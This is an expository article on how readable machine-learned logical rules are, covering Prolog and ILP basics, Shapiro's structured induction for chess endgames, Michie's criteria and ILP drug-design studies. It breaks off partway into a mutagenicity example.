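# Can people understand logical rules learned by machines?

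## How to read a learned logical rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer generalises from examples and writes the result as logical rules. These rules form a program, often in Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic, whereas most other learning systems produce numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Researchers in the field have long held that people can read such programs. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, write that logic programs "can be easily read by humans" because logic resembles natural language. Current work still relies on this idea. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), for example, turns the behaviour of a trained software agent into rules so that practitioners can inspect and validate its decisions.

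Whether a person can understand, check and use a rule that a machine has found depends on the rule, the person and what counts as understanding. To judge this, the reader needs to know a little Prolog.

### Facts, clauses and recursion

Here are six facts about a family.

```
father(jake,alice).    mother(matilda,alice).
father(bill,ted).      mother(alice,ted).
father(ted,bob).       mother(jill,bob).
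```

Each fact consists of a predicate, which names a relation, and the people it relates. By convention, `father(jake,alice)` means that Jake is the father of Alice. This order isn't clear from the notation itself, and a reader who guesses it backwards will misread everything that follows. The facts belong to a larger family tree that Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues used in trials with students in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*.

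A statement with conditions is a rule, or clause:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

The part before `:-` is the head and the part after it is the body. The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Capital letters are variables. X can stand for anyone, but it must stand for the same person throughout the clause. In English, X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the mother of Y. If X is Jake, Z is Alice and Y is Ted, both conditions match facts in the list, so Jake is a grandparent of Ted.

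That clause covers only maternal grandfathers. A full definition in terms of fathers and mothers takes four clauses. Prolog treats these as alternatives, so the head holds if the body of any one of them holds.

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

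With a helper predicate for "parent", three clauses do the same work.

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

The ancestor relation is usually defined recursively, because no fixed number of generations covers every ancestor. In a recursive rule, the predicate in the head also appears in the body.

```
ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).
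ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y).
```

A parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. To prove that Jake is an ancestor of Bob, Prolog applies the recursive clause to Jake and Alice, applies it again to Alice and Ted, and finishes with the non-recursive clause for Ted and Bob. The two clauses cover a family of any depth. Cropper and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the last element of a list. Without recursion, the learner needs a separate clause for every length of list.

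### The learning problem

In ILP the machine has to find such clauses for itself. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the task with three sets: background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. The learner has to return a hypothesis H, itself a logic program, such that

- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The sign ⊨ means "entails", which here means that if everything in B and H is true, e must be true. A hypothesis is complete if it entails every positive example and consistent if it entails no negative example.

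Let B be the six family facts. The positive examples are the four true grandparent pairs: Jake and Ted, Matilda and Ted, Bill and Bob, and Alice and Bob. The negative examples are `grandparent(jake,alice)`, `grandparent(jill,bob)` and `grandparent(bob,bill)`. The father-of-a-father clause alone covers only one of the four pairs, Bill and Bob, so it is consistent but incomplete. The ancestor program, renamed "grandparent", covers all four pairs but is inconsistent because it also makes Jake a grandparent of his daughter Alice. The four-clause program and the version with "parent" are both complete and consistent, so the definition alone gives no reason to prefer either.

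Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021) describe a basic learning loop in *Explanation as a process*. The learner generates a clause that covers at least one remaining positive example and no negative ones, adds it to the hypothesis, removes the positive examples it covers, and repeats until none remain. On the family facts, this can produce the four-clause program in four rounds, since each clause covers exactly one of the four pairs. Real data contain errors, so most systems accept imperfect hypotheses, and a rule they learn may be wrong about some of the examples it was learned from. Cropper and Dumančić explain that Aleph, a widely used ILP system, by default scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones.

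Even a perfect score leaves room for error. Suppose B also defines "parent" and "ancestor", and the learner returns this:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y).
```

The clause entails all four positive examples and none of the three negative ones, so it solves the problem as stated. But it also makes Jake, Bob's great-grandfather, a grandparent of Bob. The examples did not include that pair.

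### Why an expert can work with such rules

An expert can catch that mistake by reading, and the vocabulary is a large part of the reason. Apart from predicates that the learner adds itself, the conditions in a clause come from the background knowledge, and people supply the background knowledge. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code in answer set programming, a relative of Prolog. They discussed the terms with legal experts and kept one predicate for one concept, such as violence, wherever it appeared in the code. From an encoded past judgment their system learned a rule that amounts to this:

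```
damage(R,V) :- slap(R,V), agent(R), agent(V), R != V.
```

One learned rule is that whoever slaps another person does that person damage. A lawyer can accept or dispute this without knowing how the system learned it. The rules are readable partly because of the researchers' own work, though. For theft and robbery, they wrote the 11 candidate rules themselves and the system chose among them. For beatings and personal injuries, they let the system build candidates from a list of permitted predicates. It then had 93,996 to consider and took about nine minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a list of 21.

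The form of a clause also makes it easier to read. *4.1.2 Programs*, from SICS's manual for SICStus Prolog, likens clauses to sentences of natural language and predicate names to verbs. One can read such a sentence as true or false and ignore what the computer does with it. The tutorial *Reading Prolog Programs* illustrates the difference with a two-clause program for joining lists. The clauses can be read as two sentences: joining the empty list to any list gives that list, and putting an element at the front of the first list puts it at the front of the result. Following Prolog as it joins [x,y] to [z] takes eight numbered steps, with a new set of variables to track at each call.

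A person who doubts a rule can also list the cases it covers. Given the query `grandparent(X,bob)`, Prolog returns every X that makes the statement true, in this case Bill and Alice. Given `grandparent(X,Y)`, the correct program returns four pairs and the faulty one returns six. Anyone who knows the family will notice that the pair Jake and Bob is wrong.

For a single answer there is a proof, which records the clauses and facts that produced it:

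```
grandparent(alice,bob)
    parent(alice,ted)
        mother(alice,ted)      (fact)
    parent(ted,bob)
        father(ted,bob)        (fact)
```

Finzel and colleagues built a question-and-answer system on trees of this kind. Their learner had learned two clauses for when one living being tracks down another: carnivores track down herbivores, and herbivores track down plants. A user can ask what tracking down means and get both clauses, or ask why Bobby tracks down a dandelion and get the relevant clause with the names filled in: Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. The user can then ask why Bobby is a herbivore, and continue down the tree to a bare fact, such as that Bobby is a rabbit, where the system can show a picture. Dovier and colleagues attach English phrases to their rules, so that the tree for a verdict is in words: Carlo injured Beatrice, because he caused her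 a skin lesion and had general intent to harm her. A proof explains only one answer, so the tree for Alice and Bob would look just as convincing if the program were wrong about Jake.

Finally, a person can repair a clause. Changing `ancestor(Z,Y)` to `parent(Z,Y)` fixes the faulty grandparent rule without changing the rest of the program. Dovier and colleagues make such repairs by hand after testing the encoded law on known criminal cases. When a rule is too strict, they add a condition of the form "not exception" and a new predicate that describes the exceptional circumstances. They also mark every rule learned from a past judgment, so that users can see whether a conclusion rests on the legal code or on past judgments, which Italian courts treat only as guidance.

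### Where the advantages weaken

The expert's vocabulary runs out when the learner coins predicates of its own. Predicate invention is the introduction of a predicate that H defines and B does not contain. If B holds only fathers and mothers, the short grandparent program requires it, and the new predicate gets a placeholder name. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, use `inv`, so that the main clause reads:

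```
grandparent(X,Y) :- inv(X,Z), inv(Z,Y).
```

Two further clauses make `inv` hold between a mother and her child and between a father and his. Most readers will see that `inv` means "parent", but only because they already have the concept. Gentili and colleagues give a second example from university records. A learned clause gives a probability that a professor advises a student if both have worked on a project and a relation called `r_1_1` holds between them and the project. A reader has to look up the clause for `r_1_1`, see that it requires a joint publication from the project, and decide that "collaborated on" would be a fair name. Gentili and colleagues note that renaming by hand is usually unfeasible in a theory with many rules because it takes an expert in the domain. Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate public for a group of people if it is in everyone's background knowledge,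 and private otherwise. A legal term, for example, can be public for judges but private for the defendant.

A familiar name doesn't guarantee that a rule defines the familiar concept either. In robbery cases, it matters how tightly an object adhered to the victim's body. When Dovier and colleagues had ChatGPT encode this concept, the head of the rule used the correct legal term, but the body defined it as the thief's gaining control of the object, which is a different concept.

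Negation causes a different kind of trouble. The encoded rule for theft by snatching reads:

```
theft_snatch(R,V) :- theft(R,V,C), res_violence(R,C),
                     not person_violence(R,V).
```

The clause for snatch theft requires that R steals C from V, uses force on the object, and does not use violence on the person, which would make the crime robbery. The "not" is negation as failure, so the condition holds whenever the program cannot prove violence. If the victim was bruised but nobody entered the bruises into the file, the verdict is snatch theft. Adding the bruises and a rule that links them to violence removes that verdict, even though the clause has not changed. With clauses that don't contain "not", a new fact can only add conclusions. A reader therefore can't understand a negated condition from the clause alone, because its meaning depends on every rule and fact that might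 prove the statement being negated.

Order also matters, at least in Prolog, which tries clauses from top to bottom and conditions from left to right. In *3.2 Clause ordering, goal ordering, and termination*, Blackburn, Bos and Striegnitz (2003) take a program for descendants with the same shape as the ancestor program, then swap its two clauses and the two conditions in the recursive one. The program is logically unchanged, but a query that used to succeed now sends Prolog into a loop, because to prove that somebody is a descendant it must first prove that somebody is a descendant. An expert who tidies up a learned program could cause such a loop by accident. Prolog also has a command, the cut, that stops the search for alternatives, and Cropper and Dumančić concede that a program containing cuts has to be read as a procedure. Datalog, a restricted form of Prolog, avoids the problem but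 does not support structures such as lists.

A recursive rule can be hard to understand even when the order is right. Muggleton and colleagues describe the ancestor program as short but high in cognitive complexity. Each of its clauses makes an acceptable English sentence, but to see what they define together, a reader has to imagine applying the recursive clause to its own results and check that the process ends. Listing the covered cases doesn't help with a recursive program over lists, because there may be infinitely many.

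### Reading a clause, grasping a program, checking it

These difficulties involve different abilities. Reading one clause requires knowing what its predicates mean and how the if-then form works. Understanding a program requires knowing what its clauses do together, including how a "not" affects rules elsewhere and how a recursive clause affects itself, and this tends to be harder for larger programs. Checking whether a program is correct is a separate ability, since a person who thoroughly understands the faulty grandparent program can predict each of its answers and still report that Jake is Bob's grandparent.

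Checking a program requires comparing it with something outside it, which Drabent (2025) calls a specification in *On systematic construction of correct logic programs*. A program is correct if every answer it gives is compatible with the specification, and complete if it gives every answer the specification requires. (In ILP, "complete" refers only to the positive examples.) For programs without negation, one can establish correctness by checking each clause separately. Any values for the variables that make the body true according to the specification must also make the head true. The faulty clause fails this test because Jake is a parent of Alice and Alice is an ancestor of Bob, but Jake is not a grandparent of Bob.

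Completeness cannot be checked one clause at a time. The father-of-a-father clause is correct, but reading it alone does not show that grandmothers are missing. The reader has to go through the required answers and find, for each, a clause that can produce it from other required answers. A program that passes this check may still run forever, as the reordered descendant program does, so Drabent treats termination separately. If the program uses negation, the specification must also distinguish statements that must fail from those that may fail.

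Everyone knows the specification of a grandparent. An expert in Italian criminal law knows much of the specification for that field, with gaps where the courts disagree. A scientist who uses ILP to learn why some molecules are active and others are not has no specification, and can check a new rule only against examples, the field's existing theory, or further experiments.

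## Chess rules that experts could not follow, 1976–1995

Soybean disease was one of the first subjects on which experts could compare learned rules with their own. In the 1970s, people who built expert systems (programs that give specialist advice) usually interviewed a specialist and typed in the answers as if-then rules. The work was slow, and Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, considers one working rule per person per day adequate progress. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, add that experts overrate their ability to state the rules they follow, and that the more complex a skill is, the less of it they can put into words. But experts can choose good examples for an apprentice, and a computer can also generalise from examples.

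Ryszard Michalski of the University of Illinois and his colleagues began using programs to learn rules for diagnosing soybean diseases in 1976. In 1980 Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for 15 diseases, one taken from plant pathologists and one that a program learned from 290 diagnosed plants. The learned rules ranked the correct disease first for about 98% of 340 further plants, compared with about 72% for the experts' rules. Shapiro writes that experts could understand the learned rules and check them mentally, though in the same chapter he calls their transparency "reasonable, although not ideal".

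In 1983 Michalski made this kind of readability a general requirement for machine learning. He wrote that its results should be symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same observations. Each component should make sense as a single chunk of information that a person could put directly into natural language. Michalski did not say how to measure the similarity. He also took the expert's way of writing as the standard, although the experts' own rules in the soybean study were less accurate than the learned ones.

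### How ID3 builds a tree

Ross Quinlan's program ID3, from 1979, did not meet such a demand. It learns a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads either to another question or to a decision. Shapiro gives the example of deciding whether to use an umbrella. The weather can be wet, dry or blustery, and the person may or may not be sheltered or already soaked, which makes 12 possible cases. The umbrella is worth using in only one case, when it is wet and the person is neither sheltered nor soaked.

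ID3 has to decide which question to put first. It measures the uncertainty in a group of examples by its entropy. If a fraction p of the examples belong to one class and the rest to the other, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when all the examples belong to one class and 1 when they divide evenly between two. For the 12 umbrella cases it is H(1/12), or about 0.41. Asking about the weather puts four cases in the "wet" group, including one "use", which gives that group an entropy of 0.81. The other eight cases are all "don't use", so their entropy is 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.27, compared with 0.33 for asking either about shelter or whether the person is soaked. The weather question leaves the least uncertainty, so ID3 puts it at the top. ID3 then repeats the calculation inside the "wet" group, where the two remaining questions tie and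 it takes the one listed first.

```
weather
    dry: don't use
    blustery: don't use
    wet: sheltered
        yes: don't use
        no: soaked
            yes: don't use
            no: use
```

When there are many examples, ID3 builds a tree from a small sample and looks for exceptions among the rest. It adds some of these to the sample and builds a new tree, repeating this until it finds no more exceptions. This method suits chess endgames, where few pieces remain on the board, because a computer can list every position with its correct result. A tree without exceptions on that list is correct for the whole endgame. Chess researchers therefore had a complete specification, which the scientist with the active molecules lacks.

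### Accurate trees that experts could not follow

Quinlan applied ID3 to the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight. According to Shapiro, the learned programs ran five times as efficiently as the best ones people had written. But Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, in a student project report that Shapiro reprints, write that even experts found Quinlan's tree inscrutable because it was too large and disorganised to memorise. In another student report that Shapiro reprints, Robert Reinke and Daniel Fraisl observe that people can execute ID3's rules but rarely understand them. None of these writers describes testing whether readers could understand the rules, and Gordon and Schoppers concede that they know of no evidence that people cannot understand such trees.

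One of the trees Shapiro printed shows the difficulty. He used ID3 to learn when White wins with king and pawn against king. The tree has 79 nodes, counting questions and verdicts, and classifies all 83,622 positions correctly. A chess player knows that Black's main hope is to get the king in front of the pawn. One part of the tree asks whether Black's king can get ahead of the pawn, and "yes" leads to a draw, as one would expect. In another part, the same question comes after ten others, and "yes" means that Black loses while "no" means a draw. This is correct for the positions that reach that point, but only because the ten earlier answers have ruled out all the others, so a reader would have to keep all ten in mind to make sense of it.

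ID3 chooses the question that best separates the examples still in the group. The entropy calculation it uses doesn't measure whether a chess player would ask that question at that point or regard the resulting group as a kind of position. A tree can therefore be small, fast and entirely correct even if players have no name for any of its groups of positions.

### The human window

Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh research that included Shapiro's thesis, looked for programs that a person could both understand and carry out. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino explain the idea by comparing two extreme ways to program an endgame.

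A chess endgame can be stored as a lookup table that pairs every position with its result or best move. M. R. B. Clarke's table for king and pawn against king, published in 1977, had 98,304 entries. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories made one for king and queen against king and rook with about 4 million entries. A person could play perfectly by looking up each move in a printed copy, but the entries give no reasons for the moves. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, the international masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day tried to win with the queen against Thompson's table. In theory the queen wins from nearly every starting position, and masters can ordinarily beat any human defender, but neither man won despite many attempts. They wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but Thompson had none to offer.

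The other extreme is a tiny program that contains the rules of chess and searches through the possible moves and replies. Anyone who plays chess can understand it and check that it is correct, but nobody can carry it out by hand. In king and pawn against king, each position has about seven possible moves, and a win can take 38 moves, counting both sides. Shapiro puts the full search at 7³⁸ positions, more than 10³².

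Programs between the extremes store some knowledge and do some calculation. Michie used the term "human window" for the part of this range where a person can both understand a program and execute it. He wanted programs to fall there for practical reasons. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a rolling mill and kept its operators on to supervise. The operators could not understand what the control system was doing, so they stood back and intervened too late, and productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls. Van Emden and Vellino report that Michie saw the same danger in air-traffic control, medical diagnosis and nuclear power stations.

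Even a program of moderate size can be too hard for people to understand, however. In 1977 Don Beal wrote a table of 48 rules for king and pawn against king. It was correct and very fast, but Shapiro calls it completely opaque to human inspection. *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (Niblett, 1982) reports similar trouble with strategies that Ivan Bratko had written for king and rook against king and knight. Bratko's first version made errors, and Niblett showed that the second was incorrect too. Niblett argues that any attempt to build a correct strategy for this endgame leads to a system that is "conceptually opaque" and hard to modify. Beal and Bratko wrote their rules by hand, so machine learning can't be the only cause of the problem.

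### Shapiro's structured induction

Shapiro wanted a machine to learn "brain-compatible" rules, meaning rules that a person could understand and apply mentally to any case. The method he developed with Niblett is modeled on ordinary programming. An expert divides the problem into named subproblems and divides these again, until each depends on features that a programmer can code directly. ID3 then learns a small decision tree for each subproblem, starting at the lowest level. Once the expert is satisfied with a tree, its name becomes a single question in the tree above.

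Shapiro first tried this on king and pawn against king, with Black to move. Niblett acted as the expert and divided the problem into five subproblems, largely as a chess textbook does. They included whether the pawn can run to the far end without help from its king, whether it is on the edge of the board, where special rules apply, and whether White can reach one of the standard winning formations. One extra feature covered positions in which Black can stop either of two White plans but not both. The correct results came from a complete table.

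The second problem was harder. White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a king and a rook. The task is to decide whether White wins with White to move. The chess books Shapiro consulted did not cover this case, and the masters he asked doubted that anyone could write a full set of rules. He had no table for the endgame at this stage, so people had to supply the examples.

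The expert breakdown rests on one idea. With the pawn so close to promotion, White can fail to win only if something delays the promotion and Black can exploit the delay. ID3's top tree, rewritten in Prolog with P for a position, comes to two clauses:

```
won(P) :- rook_capturable(P).
won(P) :- not delay(P), not square_guarded(P),
          not stalemate(P), not delayed_skewer(P).
```

White wins by safely capturing the rook. Failing that, White wins unless Black has a useful delay, guards the promotion square, benefits from stalemate or can prepare a skewer. (In a skewer the rook attacks the king, and when the king moves away the rook takes the piece behind it.) The tree for `delay` corresponds to five more clauses:

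```
delay(P) :- mate_threat_delay(P).
delay(P) :- king_on_promotion_square_delay(P).
delay(P) :- check_delay(P).
delay(P) :- double_attack_delay(P).
delay(P) :- hidden_check_delay(P).
```

The first four of these conditions are subproblems with trees of their own, and two of those trees refer to further subproblems. There are nine trees on four levels in all. Almost all are linear, meaning each answer either settles the matter or leads to the next question, without side branches. Shapiro allowed at most seven questions per tree for this endgame and tried to keep each feature's code short enough to fit on one screen. When one feature's code grew to 55 lines, he turned that feature into a subproblem with five features, none longer than 21 lines.

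Shapiro, Gordon and Schoppers, none of them a strong player, produced the first version in four person-weeks, using 101 examples. A later check showed that it gave the wrong result for 1,918 of the 209,718 positions, less than 1%. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then looked for positions that would break the rules. After another six person-weeks and a total of 364 examples, 15 errors remained. Shapiro found these only when a complete table became available, and he corrected them in under two hours. Comparing the table with the rules also exposed an error in the table, which had recorded a stalemate as a win.

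For comparison, Shapiro gave ID3 all the low-level features at once, without the expert's breakdown.

| | King and pawn v. king | King and pawn on a7 v. king and rook |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 83,622 | 209,718 |
| Structured: number of trees | 6 | 9 |
| Structured: total nodes | just over 80 | 108 |
| Unstructured: nodes in one tree | 79 (among the smallest of 128) | 82 (smallest of 50); about 96 on average |
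| Examples needed, structured | 60 | 61 |
| Examples needed, unstructured | 304 | 175 |
| Final accuracy, both methods | 100% | 100% |

The structured programs are no smaller than the unstructured ones. In the rook endgame they are larger, and they take somewhat more computation to run. If they are easier to understand, it is because a person can read them one tree at a time and each tree has a name that means something in chess.

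Dividing the problem into subproblems also left ID3 with much less to learn. Shapiro had ID3 learn without the subproblems from the 61 examples that had been enough for the structured solution. The resulting trees classified about 72% of positions correctly on average, compared with 62% for answering "won" every time. Using a measure based on entropy, he estimated that the expert's structure accounted for 84% of the solution's power to classify positions. He cautioned that this estimate would be too high if ID3 simply copes better with a few features at a time. Even the unstructured trees relied partly on the experts, since they used features that people had devised for the structured version.

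### Readable in whose judgement?

Shapiro calls the improved readability the most important result of the work, but he did not test it. He rated the methods himself, calling unstructured trees learned from a table "poor", structured trees learned from a table "good" and structured trees learned from an expert's examples "excellent". No one tested whether a player who had not helped to make the rules could use them to judge a new position, although the definition of "brain-compatible" practically describes that test.

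The closest thing to outside evidence is one expert's opinion of the program's explanations. On Michie's suggestion, Shapiro had the program print a comment for each question as it classified a position. For one sample position, he wrote out three versions of the explanation: the full nested dialogue, a rearranged version that led from facts to conclusions, and a short version that kept only the facts that mattered. Kopec preferred the short one and liked the full dialogue least, but he was judging a single position from an endgame he had spent weeks on.

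Errors in Shapiro's own manual suggest that a test would have been worthwhile. He translated the nine trees into English as a possible teaching aid. One of them decides whether Black can soon attack the promotion square. The learned tree requires that Black's king not be in the rook's way and that at least one of four other conditions hold. The manual joins all five conditions with "and", so Black's king would have to be on the a-file and on the eighth rank at once. The manual also leaves stalemate out of the top rule. Shapiro knew the rules best, but he mistranslated two of them, and a player who learned from his manual would misjudge thousands of positions.

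A feature's clear name can also hide unclear code, so the tree that uses it still looks tidy. One feature in the rook endgame is described as "a very simple pattern applies", but its code is a complicated set of conditions on ranks and files that covers a stalemate, a skewer and a perpetual check. In the pawn endgame, Shapiro and Niblett often altered a feature's code to remove a single error, and Shapiro admits that the results were cumbersome and opaque.

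The program could also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. The experts had supplied a feature for checkmate, but ID3 left it out of the tree because other features already produced the right result. In one position, White's king is on a8 and already checkmated. The program correctly answers that White hasn't won, but the reason it prints is that the king is on the promotion square. Shapiro thought experts should be able to impose conditions on a tree, such as requiring it to include checkmate.

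### Clancey on the reasons behind rules

William Clancey found a similar gap in rules that people had written. In 1983 he published an analysis of MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN could display the rules behind any conclusion, and Clancey had tried to use them to teach medical students. He found that the rules' uniform if-then form hid much of what a student needed to know.

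One of his examples is a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule leaves out the reason, which is that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth permanently. A student who knows only the rule has no basis for deciding, as a doctor who knows the reason can, that a dangerous infection matters more than stained teeth.

Another rule first checks that the patient is over 17, then that the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition mainly prevents questions about whether a small child drinks, but it looks exactly like medical evidence to someone reading the rule. The order of the conditions can also reflect a diagnostic strategy that isn't written in any rule.

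MYCIN's rules would meet much of Michalski's demand, because experts supplied them and each reads easily in English. Clancey's criticism therefore applies to learned rules too, perhaps more strongly. An expert who writes a rule can at least explain why it includes a condition, whereas ID3 includes a question because it separates the examples. Shapiro's subproblems supply some of the missing explanation, since a name such as "delay because of a double attack" gives a player an idea of why the conditions below it matter.

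### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if it uses sample data to improve its performance on later data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion further requires that people be able to use what the system expresses. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues later made the last criterion more precise by requiring that people who are taught the result perform better than people who study only the training data.

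Quinlan's trees meet the weak criterion. On a literal reading, they also meet the strong one, because a decision tree is explicit and symbolic even when no expert can follow it. Only the ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment with people. Shapiro's trees might have met it, but he did not run such an experiment, and the first one came nearly three decades after Michie's proposal.

Michie and Hayes-Michie were working towards this goal in the same year, on endgames that no one had mastered. John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied king and two bishops against king and knight, for which the project had a complete table. Tests showed that he had mastered only part of the endgame. They then moved to two bishops against a queen, which has about 100 million positions, and asked 13 grandmasters to divide one of the longest solutions into phases. Three replied,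 and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Michalski's standard cannot be applied to such endgames, because there is no expert description for the machine's rules to resemble. Shapiro's method cannot be applied either, because it needs an expert who can break the problem up. Michie and Hayes-Michie therefore placed their hopes in DUCE and CIGOL, two programs by Stephen Muggleton that introduce intermediate concepts automatically, an early form of predicate invention.

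Most of the field did not require learned rules to be comprehensible. Under Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook definition, a program learns if its performance on some task, by some measure, improves with experience. This definition is close to Michie's weak criterion and does not mention people. Muggleton and colleagues suggest that the field focused on accuracy because researchers could easily measure it on new examples, while they had no comparable measure of comprehensibility. In their view, definitions based on accuracy alone favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

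Researchers who still wanted readable rules relied on rules of thumb. In work on chess strategies published in the mid-1990s, Michael Bain and Muggleton used an informal limit of 7±2 clauses per predicate. The number comes from the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Shapiro had already set a similar limit of seven questions per tree, and he later cited his results as showing that people can process linear trees of about that length. But he had set the limit before ID3 learned the trees for the rook endgame, so the results could not show that eight questions would have been too many. In the pawn endgame, where he did not enforce the limit, one tree had eight questions and another had ten.

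Miller's experiments tested short-term memory for items such as digits or words, whereas a reader can look back at a page of rules. The limit also applies equally to all clauses, regardless of their length or what they refer to. For example, the two-clause ancestor program is well within the limit, but its recursion makes it hard to follow.

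## What scientists learned from machine-made rules, 1992–2026

In the early 1990s, ILP researchers applied their systems to drug design, where they had no complete table of answers like those for chess endgames. A rule that surprises a chemist may be a discovery, or it may fit only the few dozen molecules the computer learned from.

Reports on this work often credit the rules with giving scientists insight. Accuracy isn't enough to show this, since an equation can predict well without teaching anyone anything. Four questions are more useful: whether the rule was new to experts, whether they could state it in their own terms, whether evidence from outside the training data supported it, and whether it changed what they did next. A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. One that repeats a textbook may be clear and well supported but not new, and a surprising one may never be followed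 up in a laboratory. Even a rule that passes all four need not meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, since none of them measures how well people perform.

### Antibiotics and a known binding site

In 1992 Ross King, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published rules about antibiotics related to the drug trimethoprim. These drugs block dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that bacteria use to make DNA, and some block it more strongly than others. King, Sternberg and Srinivasan returned to the problem in *Relating Chemical Activity to Structure* (1995) to compare learned rules with the results of standard statistical methods.

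The 55 drugs share a core with three positions, numbered 3, 4 and 5, where a chemist can attach different groups of atoms. One fact is enough to describe a drug:

```
struc(d55, cl, nh2, ch3).
```

Drug 55 has chlorine at position 3, an amino group at position 4 and a methyl group at position 5. Other facts grade each group for properties such as size and polarity, so `polar(br, polar3)` means that bromine has a polarity of 3. The examples are pairs of drugs, and `great(d1,d2)` means that drug 1 blocks the enzyme more strongly than drug 2. From 1,394 true pairs and as many false ones, the ILP system Golem learned nine clauses. This is one of them, with slightly tidied variable names:

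```
great(Drug1,Drug2) :-
    struc(Drug1,Pos3,Pos4,_),
    struc(Drug2,_,_,h),
    h_donor(Pos3,h_don0),
    pi_acceptor(Pos3,pi_acc0),
    polar(Pos3,Polarity), great0_polar(Polarity),
    size(Pos3,Size), less3_size(Size),
    polar(Pos4,_).
```

The underscore means "anything", and `h` is hydrogen, which fills any position with no added group. In English, drug 1 is stronger than drug 2 if drug 2 has no added group at position 5, drug 1 has a group at position 4, and drug 1 also has a small, somewhat polar group at position 3 that scores zero both for donating hydrogen bonds and for accepting electrons from neighbouring bonds.

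Taken literally, the condition on position 4 requires only that whatever is there have some polarity value. King and colleagues translate it as "not hydrogen", which is correct only if the background knowledge lists no polarity for hydrogen. A chemist who had the clause without the background facts could not have known whether that translation was right.

King and colleagues used rules like this one to work out that positions 3 and 5 of the drug lie partly buried in a water-repelling part of the enzyme. Independent evidence, from crystals of the enzyme with such drugs attached, showed that they were right. The finding wasn't new, though. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery Using Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton, 1999) describes the insights as comparable to the literature on the known shape of the enzyme's pockets. Because the researchers' reading of the rules matched a known answer, the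 case gives some reason to trust a chemist's reading of such rules where the answer is still unknown.

King and colleagues also learned some chemistry from the other methods, though it took more work. They extracted a few trends from a regression equation with seven variables and from a decision tree with 49 leaves. One trend from the tree partly matches the clause above, since both favour a group at position 3 that has some polarity and donates no hydrogen bonds. They found the Prolog rules much easier to interpret, but they were judging their own rules, and they call their assessment of understandability subjective.

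Two further drug problems show how often the evidence ran out. For triazines, anti-cancer drugs that act on the same enzyme, the rules predicted what kind of group should sit at position 4. No one had yet made crystals of the enzyme with triazines, so King and colleagues could not judge whether the prediction was right. They then turned to variants of tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, where neither the biological mechanism nor a protein structure was known. One of the rules reads:

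```
better_acinh(Drug1,Drug2) :-
    alk_groups(Drug1,N1), alk_groups(Drug2,N2),
    gt(N2,N1), ring_substitution(Drug2,1).
```

According to one of the tacrine rules, drug 1 blocks the enzyme acetylcholinesterase more strongly than drug 2 if drug 2 has more alkyl groups (small hydrocarbon units) in its side chain and a benzene ring with one hydrogen atom replaced. The tacrine rules came closest to changing what chemists did, because the researchers used them to propose new compounds that might be less toxic than tacrine. They published the structure of one of these compounds and said they knew of no laboratory tests on it.

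### A warning sign for mutagens

Nitroaromatic compounds occur in car exhaust and in the manufacture of thousands of industrial chemicals. Some of them cause mutations, and the highly mutagenic ones can cause cancer. In 1991 A. K. Debnath and other chemists fitted a regression equation to results from the Ames test, a standard lab test for mutagenicity. The equation used a compound's hydrophobicity (its preference for an oily solvent over water), the energy of its lowest empty electron orbital, and two yes-or-no flags. One flag marked compounds with three or more fused rings. The chemists added the other for just five compounds, the acenthrylenes, which for unknown reasons were much less mutagenic than expected. They left 42 compounds out of the equation.

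In *Theories for mutagenicity*, Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) ran Progol, a newer ILP system, on the same 230 compounds, 138 active and 92 inactive. These molecules are too varied to share a core, so the researchers described them atom by atom.

```
atm(d2, d2_1, c, 22, 0.067).
bond(d2, d2_1, d2_2, 7).
```

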